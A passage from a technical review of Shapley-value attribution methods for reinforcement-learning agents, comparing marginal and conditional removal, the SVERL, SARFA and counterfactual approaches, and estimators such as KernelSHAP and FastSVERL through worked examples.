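For the critic that reads only distance, u is 9 and v is 8, which gives the 0 and −0.5 in the table. A critic that reads only the arrow has u = 8 and v = 9, so the two attributions swap. For a neural network that takes in both features, u and v could be almost anything, because no reward corrected them. With u = 13 and v = 8, the arrow gets +1 and the distance gets −1.5, although the critic's estimates at both real junctions are exactly right.

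Conditional removal has its own problem, which isn't limited to the example of the two road signs. Sundararajan and Najmi observe that if none of a state's feature values occurs in any other state in the data, whichever feature is added first identifies the state and receives the whole difference. All the features then get equal shares, whatever the model computes. Continuous features are especially prone to this because their values, such as a robot's joint angles, rarely repeat exactly. In a linear model of diabetes progression with ten features, adding a tiny amount of noise to the data made all ten attributions identical.

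The usual remedy is to average over states that are close to the known values instead of equal to them. Sundararajan and Najmi tried tolerances of a tenth and a fifth of a standard deviation, got different attributions from each, and found no clear way to choose the amount of smoothing. One can instead learn a model of the conditional distribution, but the attributions then also depend on how good that model is.

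### When the visits change and the critic does not

Both rules average over the states that the agent visits. Suppose that two out of three journeys in the vehicle's log end after the first junction. The first state now makes up three quarters of the visits, and the average value falls from 8.5 to 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 9 = 8.25. The critic network and its outputs are unchanged, but the conditional attributions shrink from −0.25 to −0.125 each in the first state and grow from 0.25 to 0.375 each in the second. Under marginal removal, the distance-only critic's attribution to distance in the first state also shrinks, from −0.5 to −0.25.

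In both cases only the baseline has changed, so neither is an error. But a changing baseline makes attributions hard to compare over time. An agent's policy changes during training and takes it to different states, so a feature's attribution can rise or fall between two checkpoints even where the critic's output is unchanged. Using the same reference states for both checkpoints would separate changes in the critic from changes in the baseline, but at least one checkpoint would then be compared with states that its policy doesn't visit in those proportions.

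Beechey and colleagues also show that, under conditional removal, every feature's attributions average exactly zero over the steady-state distribution. In the uneven example, direction's average is 0.75 × (−0.125) + 0.25 × 0.375 = 0. Averaging the attributions over an agent's experience therefore can't show which features matter most overall. Averaging their absolute values avoids the cancellation but discards the sign.

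### The case for giving unused features zero

Researchers have disagreed about the two rules since at least 2019. Lundberg and Lee's paper on SHAP defined w by conditional removal and used marginal removal as an approximation, assuming the features were independent. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue that w should be defined by marginal removal instead.

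The argument for the marginal w(C) is causal. It separates an object's features in the world from the numbers fed into the model. In the world, the arrow and the distance may share a common cause, such as the vehicle's location. Inside the computer, each input is a cause of the output. To find out what an input does, one sets it to a value and lets the others vary as they normally do. Seeing a 10-mile sign tells an observer which way the arrow points, but typing "10" into the distance input doesn't change the arrow input. The expected output after such an intervention is the marginal w(C). The argument doesn't require knowing what causes what on the road.

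Sundararajan and Najmi reach a similar conclusion from the axioms. The nullity axiom guarantees zero attribution to a feature that never changes w. People want that guarantee for a feature that never changes V, but under conditional removal such a feature can still change w. In the diabetes example, the linear model used only three of its ten features, yet conditional removal gave nonzero attributions to the other seven. Someone checking that a model ignores a protected characteristic could therefore wrongly conclude that the model uses it.

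Conditional removal can get the direction of a feature's effect wrong. For example, a critic might compute V = 100x + y, where x and y are 0 or 1, for an agent that visits (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1) equally often. Raising y always raises V by 1, yet the attribution to y is about +16.1 in the state (1, 0) and −7.9 in the state (1, 1). This happens because the agent sees y = 0 only when x = 1, so knowing that y = 0 raises the expected value of V. Sundararajan and Najmi use this case to show that a reader could believe the function falls as y rises.

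A feature's attribution also depends on which other features are on the list. If distance is the only one, its attribution at the first junction is −0.5. Adding the arrow halves that to −0.25, and adding a third feature that also distinguishes the junctions, such as the colour of the sign, reduces it to about −0.17. This happens even if the critic reads neither the arrow nor the colour.

Sundararajan and Najmi recommend a fixed baseline, which also gives unused features zero attribution but can still require impossible inputs. For a vehicle at (right, 10) with a baseline of (left, 2), calculating the attributions requires the critic's output for (right, 2) and (left, 10), two signs that don't exist.

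Janzing and colleagues also tested the rules on linear functions. In one experiment they repeatedly picked four measurements from a dataset of smartphone sensor readings, fitted a linear model that predicted one from the other three, and compared each attribution with the feature's weight times its distance from the average. Marginal removal came closer to this product. This is weak evidence, because marginal removal gives exactly that product for any linear function, however dependent the features are. The two sides disagree about whether the product is the correct attribution, so using it as the benchmark assumes that marginal removal is right.

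### The case against impossible inputs

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) defend conditional removal in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*. They object mainly that marginal removal runs a network on inputs unlike any it was trained on, where training did not constrain its outputs. If those outputs are arbitrary, the attributions are arbitrary too, as with u and v in the road-sign example.

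They also show that someone can exploit this. They trained a network to predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on the person's sex. The retrained network made the same predictions as the original for 98.5 per cent of the data, presumably because other features allow a network to infer sex. The importance of sex fell to zero under marginal removal but stayed about the same under conditional removal. The zero correctly indicates that the retrained network does not use the sex input, but it would be badly misleading as evidence that the network treats men and women alike.

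In another experiment, Frye and colleagues created data with 20 features that normally agree with each other apart from some noise. In the outliers, the first five features contradicted the other fifteen. A tree-based detector found every outlier, and the researchers counted an explanation as correct if those five features received the five largest attributions. Marginal removal failed on a quarter of the outliers when there was very little noise and on two thirds at the highest noise level, while conditional removal failed far less often. Marginal removal combines values from different data points, which created new contradictions between features, so the detector was reacting to outliers that the explanation method had created. The criterion favours conditional removal to some extent, because it defines the right answer by the correlations in the data, but most people would probably agree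 that those five features are why the points stand out.

Frye and colleagues also compared the rules with retraining. They predicted whether people had taken LSD from ten yes-or-no features about other drugs, and trained a separate model on each of the 1,024 subsets of those features. The resulting Shapley values agreed with those from conditional removal on a single model. This agreement supports using conditional removal to find which features carry information about the outcome, but it doesn't show which features the single model relies on.

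For reinforcement learning, Beechey and colleagues prefer conditional removal, though they say the choice may depend on the user and that their framework accepts either rule. They argue that a change in output means little if one of the two inputs being compared isn't a valid state. They also consider the guarantee that unused features get zero attribution less valuable than it sounds, since neural networks tend to use every input to some degree.

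That reply seems incomplete, because the original complaint applies to barely used features as much as to unused ones. A critic that takes 99 per cent of its estimate from the distance and 1 per cent from the arrow's direction uses both features. Marginal removal gives −0.495 to distance and −0.005 to direction, while conditional removal still gives −0.25 to each.

### Which question each rule answers

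*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) describes marginal removal as true to the model and conditional removal as true to the data, and argues from two applications that neither is right in general. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) still lists both as options and asks researchers to report which they used. For a value function, they would also need to name the policy and the states that supplied the replacement values.

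Suppose a road crew turns the first sign around, so that it now points left at 10 miles. A critic that uses only the distance still outputs 8, while one that uses only the arrow outputs 9. Conditional attributions computed before the change are identical for the two critics, so they don't reveal this difference. Marginal attributions differ, because they use each critic's output for a sign that points left at 10 miles. An engineer who wants to predict a critic's output in a changed environment therefore has good reason to prefer marginal removal, or simply to run the critic on the changed states.

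An operator watching the vehicle on its normal route, by contrast, sees the estimate drop and wants to know what about the current situation goes with low estimates. For this purpose, the arrow is as informative as the distance, and conditional removal credits both without relying on the critic's outputs for inputs it wasn't trained on. Beechey and colleagues note that the SHAP software uses marginal removal by default, so the earlier studies that ran it on value functions treated the features as independent whether or not they were.

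## Do the attributions explain the agent's prediction, its behaviour or its results?

Conditional and marginal removal hide features from the critic but not from the agent, so an attribution of V shows how the features contribute to a prediction. People often want to know other things, such as why the agent turned right or which parts of its input it needs to do well. In 2023, Beechey and colleagues built the SVERL framework (Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning) to separate these questions. In the 2025 version, they identify three things to explain: the agent's behaviour, the outcomes of that behaviour, and predictions of those outcomes.

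### Three games with the same players

In all three games the players are the features of the state, and the Shapley formula is the same. Only w(C) differs.

The behaviour game divides π(a|s), the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. Its characteristic function is

w(C) = E[π(a|S) | S_C = s_C] = Σ_s′ p(s′ | s_C) π(a|s′),

where p is the steady-state distribution. This is conditional removal, applied to the policy instead of the critic. The road-sign vehicle turns right at one of its two junctions, so with neither feature known the probability of a right turn is 0.5. At the first junction, the arrow alone or the distance alone raises it to 1, and each gets +0.25.

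The outcome game divides the return that the agent goes on to collect from s. Here the agent itself lacks the features outside C, but only in state s:

w(C) = E_μ[G | s], where

- μ(a|s′) = E[π(a|S) | S_C = s_C] if s′ = s
- μ(a|s′) = π(a|s′) in every other state.

So the agent acts on the behaviour game's probabilities in s and follows its normal policy everywhere else. If s doesn't allow some of the actions, one drops them and rescales the remaining probabilities. As with the critic's estimate, averaging over the matching states gives the closest fit to π that the known features allow.

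At the vehicle's first junction, both turns lead to the destination by equally long routes. The return is 8 whichever features the vehicle can see, so both features get an attribution of 0, although both affected the turn. At the second junction, the correct turn gives a return of 9, and the wrong turn takes the vehicle off the map for a return of −1. A vehicle that sees neither feature has to guess, and its return averages 4. Seeing either feature is enough to raise the return to 9, so the two features split the gain of 5 equally and each gets +2.5.

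The agent lacks the features on every visit to s, not just the first. One of the grids in the 2025 paper shows how the effect can accumulate. The agent starts in one of two neighbouring squares. It must go east in the left-hand square and north everywhere else, so one seventh of all its moves are east. With neither coordinate known, it leaves the left-hand square with probability 1/7 on each try, because moving north there leaves it in place. Leaving takes seven moves on average, which subtracts 7 from the return. The return from the next square is 7, so w is 0. If the agent knows both coordinates or only x, w is 6, and if it knows only y, w is 4. The Shapley values are therefore 4 for x and 2 for y.

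In the right-hand starting square, y's attribution is about −0.17. When the agent knows only the row, it can't tell the two starting squares apart, so it goes north less often than if it knew nothing.

The prediction game divides the critic's estimate among the features, and its w(C) is the average of V over matching states, as defined in the previous section. Running SHAP on V also divides this estimate, but removes features marginally instead of conditionally. The prediction game can't explain the agent's behaviour or results, because V is the expected return of an agent that observes every feature. Leaving a feature out of C removes it from the critic's prediction, but the agent whose return is being predicted still observes it.

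The 2023 paper shows the difference on its simplest grid, where north is the best move in every square. The action value of going north is 8 in the two lower squares and 9 in the two above, an average of 8.5. In a lower square, learning y lowers the prediction by 0.5 whether or not x is known, so y's prediction attribution is −0.5. But the agent would still go north and collect 8 if y were hidden from it, so y's behaviour and outcome attributions are both 0.

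Outcome attributions can also cover a whole task. The 2023 paper does this by hiding features in every state, not just one, and averaging the resulting attributions over the states the agent visits. In a grid with the same two starting squares, the average attribution is 1.43 for x and 0.64 for y. Under conditional removal, such an average is always zero for behaviour and prediction attributions.

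### Where the three explanations part

In tic-tac-toe against a perfect opponent, an agent that also plays perfectly always draws, so V is 0 in every state. This makes w(C) 0 for every set of features, and all nine squares get a prediction attribution of 0. Beechey and colleagues examine a position in which the agent will lose unless it takes the bottom-centre square. In the outcome game, the two squares that hold the opponent's marks score highest, because an agent that can't see them may fail to block. A learned critic would be slightly wrong in places, so its prediction attributions would be small nonzero numbers that reflect only its errors.

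Their version of Mastermind, the code-breaking game, shows the difference between the explanations more clearly. The agent has three guesses at a two-letter code made up of As and Bs, and each wrong guess earns a reward of −1. After each guess, it learns how many letters are in the correct position and how many belong in the other position. Suppose the code is AB and the agent guesses AA. It learns that one letter is in the correct position, which leaves AB and BA as possible codes. The agent guesses BA next, and the position clue gets a large positive attribution for both behaviour and outcome because it narrows down the codes worth trying.

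For prediction, the same clue gets a large negative attribution, even though it is useful to the agent. A clue of 0 would have left only BB, and the agent could have expected to lose no more points. The actual clue leaves two codes, so the agent expects to lose half a point.

Before the first guess, the empty row for that guess gets large positive attributions for behaviour, because it shows that the game has just begun. It gets large negative attributions for prediction, because the starting state has the lowest value. It gets 0 for outcome, because every first guess is equally good. All three explanations give high scores to the same features only in the last state, where the clues identify the code.

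Minesweeper is close to the limit of what one can compute exactly. A 4 by 4 grid with two hidden mines has 16 features and about 175,000 states. Opening a mine ends the game with a penalty, and each opened safe square shows how many of its neighbours are mines. Beechey and colleagues trained a policy with Q-learning and explained two successive positions. The agent opens square (4, 2) in the first and (4, 4) in the second, and in both positions (4, 2) gets the highest attribution for behaviour and for outcome. The prediction attributions follow a simpler pattern, in which opened squares are positive and unopened squares are negative, because more open squares usually mean less uncertainty about the mines. By that pattern, the prediction attribution of (4, 2) is negative in the first position, while the square is closed, and positive in the second.

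Beechey and colleagues explain the high score of (4, 2) by its clue, the only one that locates the second mine. That explanation fits the second position. In the first, the feature's value is "unopened", so the agent hasn't seen the clue. The score there must come from knowing that the square can still be opened, and perhaps also from what the closed square implies about the rest of the board.

The two squares that hide mines get negative outcome attributions in the second position. Beechey and colleagues suspected that seeing a square closed makes the agent more likely to open it. They checked this with the behaviour game and found that each closed square did raise the probability of opening it. The outcome attribution alone couldn't have shown this, because it measures the size of an effect on the return but not how the effect arises.

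It is easy to invent an explanation for how a feature affects performance, even when its attribution is wrong. In the 2023 paper, Beechey and colleagues reported that in Taxi, where a cab collects and delivers a passenger on a grid, the y coordinate mattered much more for performance than x. They explained this by the risk of attempting a pick-up in the wrong place. The 2025 paper reports that they had accidentally swapped the two attributions. They say the original discussion was not entirely wrong but considered only some of the feature combinations that a Shapley value averages over. A reader who sees only the scores could make the same mistake without discovering it.

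Attributions for behaviour and outcome can also differ. In one square of another grid in the 2023 paper, x contributes more than y to the probability of the best move, but the two contribute equally to the return. Knowing x also makes the worst move more likely, which the probability of the best move doesn't reflect.

### When a feature raises every action value

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) objects that SVERL doesn't explain why an agent prefers one action to another. *Reconstructing Actions To Explain Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2020) argues that attributing Q(s,a) for the chosen action isn't enough to explain this preference, since the other actions may have high values for the same reasons.

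The definition of the advantage shows why. Since Q(s,a) = V(s) + A(s,a), linearity gives

φ_i(Q) = φ_i(V) + φ_i(A),

provided that all three attributions use the same features, removal rule and reference states. The first term is about how good the state is and is the same for every action. Only the second can distinguish between actions.

Suppose a delivery vehicle reaches a fork. Let f be 1 if its tank is full and 0 if it is nearly empty, and let b be 1 if roadworks block the right-hand road and 0 otherwise. The action values are

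Q(left) = 2 + 6f and Q(right) = 3 + 6f − 2b.

The vehicle always takes the action with the higher value, so V is the larger of the two action values. With a full tank and a blocked road, it turns left. At the baseline, with a nearly empty tank and a clear road, it would turn right.

| Quantity | At the baseline | In the current state | Attribution to fuel | Attribution to roadworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
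| Q(left) | 2 | 8 | +6 | 0 |
| Q(right) | 3 | 7 | +6 | −2 |
| V | 3 | 8 | +6 | −1 |
| A(left) | −1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Q(left) − Q(right) | −1 | 1 | 0 | +2 |

The attribution of Q(left), the value of the action taken, assigns the whole value to the fuel and none to the roadworks. Yet the vehicle would turn right on a clear road however much fuel it had. The roadworks lower the state's value by 1 and raise the advantage of turning left by 1, so the two effects cancel in Q(left). Attributing the difference between the two action values correctly identifies the roadworks as the reason for turning left.

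This is an extreme case, but state values may often be much larger than the gaps between actions. In Seaquest, for instance, they are so much larger that a small error in attributing Q could easily exceed the gap that determines which action the agent takes.

Chen and colleagues respond by attributing every action's Q-value to the features and counting each feature as a vote for the action to which it contributes most. Features near the agent count more, or are the only ones counted, because in Pac-Man they had found high attributions for food and ghosts too far away to matter for the next move. The winning action is their reconstruction of the agent's choice, and the share of states in which it matches the real choice measures how well the attributions account for behaviour. At the fork, the roadworks count as a vote for left (0 against −2) and the fuel is tied. The researcher has to define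 "near" for each game, so part of any success may come from the researcher's knowledge of the game and not from the attributions.

### SARFA

*Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) also aims to explain the agent's choice of action, but its method, SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), uses occlusion instead of Shapley values. In the main example, the chess program Stockfish moves a bishop to b6 and traps Black's rook and queen. White's queen plays no part in the trap, but deleting it from the board lowers V and all the Q-values by similar amounts, so occlusion of V, or of the chosen move's Q-value, gives White's queen a high score.

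SARFA first turns the Q-values into proportions with a softmax:

P(a|s) = exp Q(s,a) / Σ_b exp Q(s,b).

Let â be the chosen action and s′ the state with one feature removed. The specificity of the feature is

Δp = P(â|s) − P(â|s′).

If removing the feature changes every Q-value by the same amount, as with the queen, the change cancels in the softmax and Δp is 0.

The second part, relevance, looks only at the other actions. Let R(a|s) be the softmax over all actions except â. SARFA measures how much the removal rearranges them with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, and converts it to a number between 0 and 1:

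D = Σ_a R(a|s′) ln[R(a|s′) / R(a|s)], K = 1/(1 + D).

K is 1 if the other actions keep their relative standing, and it approaches 0 as they change more. The feature's score is the harmonic mean of the two parts,

S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp),

which is low if either part is low.

At the fork, P(left) is 0.73. Emptying the tank leaves it at 0.73, so fuel scores 0. Clearing the road lowers it to 0.27, so Δp is 0.46. There is only one alternative to left, so the balance among alternatives cannot change, K is 1 and the roadworks score 0.63. Here SARFA agrees with the attribution of the difference. Puri and colleagues found that chess players solved more puzzles with SARFA's maps than without any.

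The relevance term is harder to defend. Puri and colleagues use it to suppress a black pawn on c6 in the same chess position, because deleting the pawn makes a different bishop move, to b4, more attractive but doesn't change the value of the chosen move. But that seems to make the pawn part of the reason why Stockfish preferred b6 to b4. The same problem arises at the fork if we add a third road, straight ahead, with a value of 7. Clearing the right-hand road then changes how the two rejected roads compare, which lowers K to 0.75 and the roadworks' score from 0.50 to 0.46, although the roadworks are still the only reason for turning left. Discounting such features, as SARFA does, suits someone who wants to see what makes the move work, as in a chess puzzle, better than someone who wants to know why the agent rejected a particular alternative.

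SARFA has other weaknesses that follow from its formula. Like occlusion, it can miss the importance of features that duplicate each other, and its scores don't add up to the value being explained. The scores also depend on the scale of the rewards, because the softmax turns a gap of 1 between two actions' values into proportions of 0.73 and 0.27, but a gap of 10 into nearly 1 and 0. If removing a feature makes the chosen action more likely, Δp is negative and the harmonic mean is no longer meaningful.

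### Counterfactual Shapley values

Shi and colleagues keep the Shapley value and change what it divides. If a* is the best action and a is an alternative, their characteristic function is

w(C) = Q_C(s_C, a*) − Q_C(s_C, a),

where Q_C is the action value learned by an agent that sees only the features in C. A second version averages this difference over all actions, which gives the best action's lead over the average action. They also define both versions for V, using the values of the states that the two actions lead to.

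In their first grid, moving right is the best action everywhere. From the corner square, it leads to a state whose value divides into 3.2 for the first coordinate and 7.8 for the second. Moving up leaves the agent in the corner, whose value divides into 3.2 and 5.8. The difference is 0 for the first coordinate and 2 for the second. The first coordinate contributes equally to both values, so it doesn't affect the choice between the actions, like the fuel at the fork.

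Shapley values are linear, so one can also compute a counterfactual Shapley value by subtracting one ordinary Shapley value from another. The useful part of the proposal is choosing to explain a difference.

The version for V has a flaw that the version for Q avoids by keeping both actions in the same state. Moving down from the corner leads to a square worth the same as the corner, so moving right beats it by the same 2 points, but the difference now divides into −1.1 and 3.1. Shi and colleagues take this as a sign that actions with equal values can still differ in their effects. A simpler reading is that the two attributions being subtracted come from squares with different coordinates, so the result mixes the reasons for the choice with the location of each square.

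Retraining also produces scores that describe a family of agents and may not describe the one whose choice needs explaining.

The numbers for Taxi are also hard to reconcile with completeness. When the passenger is on board at the destination, the best action is to drop them off. The four features' attributions for this action's lead over the average action are −1.3, −0.4, −0.02 and 0.2, which add up to about −1.5. Shi and colleagues set w to 0 when no features are known, so the total should equal the lead, which can't be negative for the best action. Either the estimated values or the calculation must be wrong, so their conclusion that the destination is the crucial feature in this state is weakly supported.

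### Were the earlier studies wrong?

In their 2023 paper, Beechey and colleagues claim that earlier uses of Shapley values in reinforcement learning were "incorrect or incomplete", and that attributions of a value function have no relation to the agent's performance or behaviour. Their conference poster gives the reason that computing such attributions never involves working out what policy the agent would follow if it lacked the features.

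It seems fair to call the earlier studies that the 2025 paper reviews "incomplete". They attributed either a value function or a policy, and none attributed the return that the agent would obtain with less information.

Only some of these attributions are "incorrect". The clearest case is a study that numbers an agent's discrete actions and uses SHAP to average the numbers. If 0 means left, 1 means brake and 2 means right, the average of left and right is "brake", which the agent never considered. Averaging is legitimate for continuous actions, such as a steering angle, and the 2025 paper accepts studies that do this as explanations of behaviour. It also accepts SHAP on V as an explanation of predictions. Those attributions correctly explain the critic, but it is a mistake to read them as explanations of the agent.

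The claim that prediction attributions have no relation to behaviour is too strong, as a later example by the same authors shows. In a dice game in the 2025 paper, the agent may re-roll either or both of two dice. The game ends with probability 0.5 after each action, and the agent receives a reward of 1 if the dice total at least 10 when it ends. The best policy keeps fives and sixes and re-rolls everything else. For a roll of 3 and 6, the prediction attributions are −0.22 and +0.23. In all 36 states, a die's attribution is negative exactly when the agent re-rolls it, so the attributions fully reveal the policy in this game, though nothing guarantees this in other environments.

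The claim is also weaker for Q than for V. In the tic-tac-toe position, V is 0 everywhere, but the blocking move has an action value of 0 and every other move has −1. Attributing the difference between the blocking move and another move would give some features nonzero values, because the same two moves are equally good in many other positions. These differences determine the move of an agent that picks the highest Q-value. But attributing them doesn't show what return the agent would get without a feature, which requires the outcome game.

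The outcome game also has a weakness, because it depends on an assumption about how an agent acts when it can't see a feature. Beechey and colleagues illustrate this with two versions of the road-sign vehicle. One follows the arrow and guesses when the arrow is hidden, and the other can use either the arrow or the distance. At the second junction, the attributions for the first version are 5 for the arrow and 0 for the distance, and those for the second are 2.5 each. Conditional removal always produces the second result, even for a vehicle that ignores the distance, so outcome attributions can credit unused features, as prediction attributions can.

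The outcome game also takes more computation than SHAP on V, which needs only the critic and a record of visited states. It requires the expected return of a modified policy for each set of features, which usually means running the agent in its environment many times.

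## How are Shapley attributions computed in practice, and what have applied studies found?

The Shapley formula requires w(C) for every subset C of the features, and 16 features have 65,536 subsets. Under marginal or conditional removal, each w(C) is an average of the critic's output over many states. With 100 states per average, an exact attribution of a single value estimate takes about 6.5 million evaluations of the critic. That is feasible for a small network, but with 36 features the same calculation takes nearly 7 trillion evaluations. In *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, Beechey and Şimşek put the practical limit of exact computation at a version of Mastermind with 15 features and over 100,000 states.

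Most people therefore estimate Shapley values. *Fast Shapley Value Estimation* (2023) points out that Shapley values are a linear transformation of the values w(C), so a suitably weighted sample of subsets can be used in place of all of them.

### Random orders and weighted regression

The most direct method samples feature orders. A program picks a state from the agent's log and overwrites its features one at a time, in a random order, with the values from the state being explained. It runs the critic after each change and credits the change in output to the feature just overwritten. It repeats the process with new orders and states, then averages the credits for each feature.

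One order takes n + 1 evaluations and gives a noisy estimate of every feature's credit. In the key-and-door example with a baseline of (0, 0), the key gets either 0 or 10 from each order, so each estimate is off by 5. The average over 100 orders is typically off by about 0.5, and halving that error takes four times as many orders. The credits within an order add up to V(s) − V(b), so with a fixed baseline the total is right after one order, and checking it doesn't reveal whether the program has sampled enough.

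KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in their paper on SHAP, turns the problem into a regression. It looks for attributions that make

w(C) ≈ w(∅) + Σ φ_i, summed over the features i in C,

as nearly true as possible for all sets C at once. It minimises the squared error, with each set weighted by

(n − 1) / [N(C) × |C| × (n − |C|)],

where N(C) is the number of sets of the same size as C. The weight is infinite for the empty set and the full set, which forces the fit to match both exactly and so guarantees completeness. With 16 features, a set of one feature counts 3,432 times as much as a set of eight. Lundberg and Lee proved that, with these weights and all the subsets, the best fit is exactly the Shapley value.

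Suppose the agent can also hold a coin worth 2, so that V = 10kd + 2c, where c is 1 if it has the coin. With three features, the six sets that are neither empty nor full all have the same weight. The best fit gives 5 to the key, 5 to the door and 2 to the coin. It fits poorly, predicting 5 for the key alone when the true value is 0, because no sum of separate contributions can reproduce a joint effect. The attributions are still exactly the Shapley values.

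In practice, the program runs the regression on a sample of subsets. Lundberg and Lee report that KernelSHAP needs fewer evaluations than order sampling to reach similar accuracy, because it estimates all the attributions jointly. The sampling method in their comparison estimates each feature separately, so reusing each order for every feature would probably reduce KernelSHAP's advantage.

Both methods work with any w(C), so neither determines how features are removed. The usual choice is marginal removal, which matches Lundberg and Lee's conditional definition only when the features are independent. Lundberg and Lee also describe a version that replaces missing features with their averages. It needs only one evaluation per subset, but it also assumes that the critic is linear. For example, the agent that spends half its time at the door with the key and half elsewhere without it has an average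 state with half a key, halfway to being at the door. V is 2.5 at that state, but the average of V over the agent's states is 5. Sampling more subsets doesn't reduce this kind of error.

### DeepSHAP's layerwise shortcut

DeepSHAP, from the same paper, avoids subsets by working backwards through the network. It builds on the earlier method DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activation in the current state with its activation in a reference state. For each simple component of the network, DeepSHAP divides an input's contribution by that input's change from the reference. The result is a multiplier, used like a slope in an ordinary gradient calculation. Multiplying back through the layers gives one multiplier per feature, and a feature's attribution is its multiplier times its change from the reference.

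Suppose the critic is V = max(0, 3a + b − 1), with the reference at (0, 0) and the current state at (1, 1). The sum inside the brackets rises from −1 to 3 and the output rises from 0 to 3, so DeepSHAP uses a multiplier of 3/4 for the maximum. It attributes 3/4 × 3 = 2.25 to feature a and 0.75 to feature b, while the exact Shapley values are 2.5 and 0.5. Both pairs add up to 3, but they differ because DeepSHAP treats the maximum as linear between the reference and the current state.

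DeepLIFT is attractive for large networks because the computation it needs hardly depends on the number of features. According to Lundberg and Lee, DeepLIFT with the average state as the reference approximates SHAP values if the features are independent and the network is linear. A deep critic will usually violate both assumptions.

### FastSVERL

All these methods compute attributions from scratch for each new state. Beechey and Şimşek's FastSVERL instead trains networks that output attributions for any state the agent visits.

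To explain V, it trains two networks. The first estimates w(C). It takes a visited state s, with every feature outside C replaced by a marker value that never occurs in the environment, and is trained to minimize the squared difference between its output and V(s). Many states become identical once masked, so the network minimizes this loss by outputting the average of their values, which is the conditional w(C). The critic stays unchanged, which avoids the difficulty of training an agent with missing inputs. Any such marker works in theory, but Beechey and Şimşek found that values far from the real ones made training unstable.

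The second network takes in a state and outputs one attribution per feature. Its loss is

[w(C) − w(∅) − Σ φ_i]², summed over the features i in C,

averaged over visited states and over sets drawn in proportion to KernelSHAP's weights. In effect, it solves KernelSHAP's regression for all states at once. Nothing in the loss forces completeness, so the method afterwards divides any shortfall equally among the features. In the coin example, a perfectly trained network outputs 3 for the key, 3 for the door and 0 for the coin. These add up to 6 instead of 12, so each feature gets another 2, which gives the correct 5, 5 and 2. Beechey and Şimşek prove that this works in general if the network is flexible enough and the training finds the best solution.

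Explaining behaviour uses the same two networks, with the policy π in place of the value function V. Explaining outcomes is harder, because w(C) is then the return of an agent that lacks some features in one state. Computing w(C) separately for every state and subset would require solving 2ⁿ × |S| reinforcement-learning problems, where |S| is the number of states. FastSVERL instead trains a single value network that takes the state to be explained and the set C as additional inputs. There is no proof that its training converges.

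#### How accurate is it?

The main test used a version of Mastermind with 8 features and 53 states, small enough to compute the exact answers. For outcome explanations, every network's mean squared error, averaged over 20 runs, fell below 0.01. An error of 0.01 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.1 in a game whose returns lie between −2 and 1. That seems accurate enough to identify the leading features but not to rank features with similar scores. The attributions were less accurate when the second network learned from an estimated w(C) instead of the exact one, because errors in the estimate carried over.

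Beechey and Şimşek then measured how training scales on grids with several dimensions. Adding features made little difference when the number of states was held fixed, but the number of updates needed to reach a given error grew roughly polynomially with the number of states when the number of features was fixed. This is much better than exponential growth in the number of features, although a new feature usually adds states. For example, a grid ten squares wide has 100 states in two dimensions and 1,000 in three.

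The largest version of Mastermind had 36 features and at least 280 billion states. When explaining predictions in it, the first network took about 990,000 updates to converge, slightly fewer than on the versions with 24 and 30 features. The second took about 920,000, roughly 50% more than on those versions. Nobody can compute the exact attributions at this size, so convergence means only that the loss stopped falling. The second network's final loss of 0.17 is hard to interpret. Beechey and Şimşek say that a loss near zero would show that the network had learned to explain the first network's estimates. But a higher loss doesn't show that it failed to, because joint effects leave some loss even when the attributions are exact. In the coin example, the lowest possible loss is about 6.7.

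#### Old data and changing agents

Both networks need states drawn from the current policy's experience. If the agent can't collect new data, FastSVERL reuses records from training and weights each one by the probability that the current policy would take the recorded action, divided by the probability under the policy at the time. A record counts three times as much if the probability has risen from 0.3 to 0.9. On the small Mastermind, this lowered the error, but not to the level reached with fresh data. On a seven-state grid, the raw weights made the error worse than using no weights, and rescaling them to add up to 1 within each training batch fixed this. The weights are a rough correction because they adjust for the action taken in a state but not for how often the current policy reaches that state.

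Beechey and Şimşek updated the explanation networks while the agent was still learning. With one or two explanation updates per agent update, the error in the explanations rose sharply as the agent's performance improved, because the explanations lagged behind the policy. With ten or fifty, the error stayed fairly low throughout training.

A variant drops the first network. Whenever the loss requires w(C), it looks up one visited state that shares the known values and uses the critic's output there. Each target is noisy but correct on average. On the small Mastermind, this halved the total training time and gave attributions as accurate as those trained on the exact w(C). Because the variant depends on finding other states with the same known values, it has the same difficulty with continuous features as any conditional removal. Beechey and Şimşek suggest learning a model of the state distribution.

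The FastSVERL experiments didn't include a comparison with KernelSHAP or order sampling, and they tracked training updates but not computing times. Sampling 1,000 orders of 16 features takes 17,000 evaluations per state, so for a handful of states, sampling almost certainly takes less computation than training two networks. FastSVERL should be more efficient for computing attributions for thousands of states or throughout training.

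### Feeding attributions back into training

Li, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *SHAP-Guided Kernel Actor-Critic for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, use a critic's attributions to train the actor. Their agent, RSA2C, doesn't use neural networks. It stores a limited number of representative states and chooses actions according to how similar the current state is to each of them. The similarity between the states s and s′ is

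exp(−½ Σ_i W_i (s_i − s′_i)²),

where W_i is the weight of feature i. RSA2C sets these weights from the Shapley values of its value critic, so a difference in a feature that contributes a lot to V makes two states less alike. The weights also enter a second critic, which estimates the advantage. Li and colleagues keep them out of the value critic, since otherwise its errors would distort the attributions, which would in turn distort the critic.

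The critic has the same kind of structure, a weighted sum of similarities to stored states. This lets RSA2C calculate the average over missing features with a formula instead of running the critic on sampled states. The KME version uses marginal removal, and the CME version uses conditional removal. The abstract reverses the two, but the equations are clear. Shapley values still require a sum over feature subsets, so a task with 105 features needs another shortcut.

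Li and colleagues tested RSA2C on three simulated tasks: swinging up a pendulum, walking on two legs and walking on four. The table gives the average returns over ten runs without added noise. SAC and PPO are standard deep reinforcement-learning algorithms.

| Method | Pendulum (3 features) | BipedalWalker | Ant (105 features) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA2C, marginal | −140 | 279 | 962 |
| RSA2C, conditional | −142 | 276 | 971 |
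| RSA2C with equal weights | −693 | 265 | 957 |
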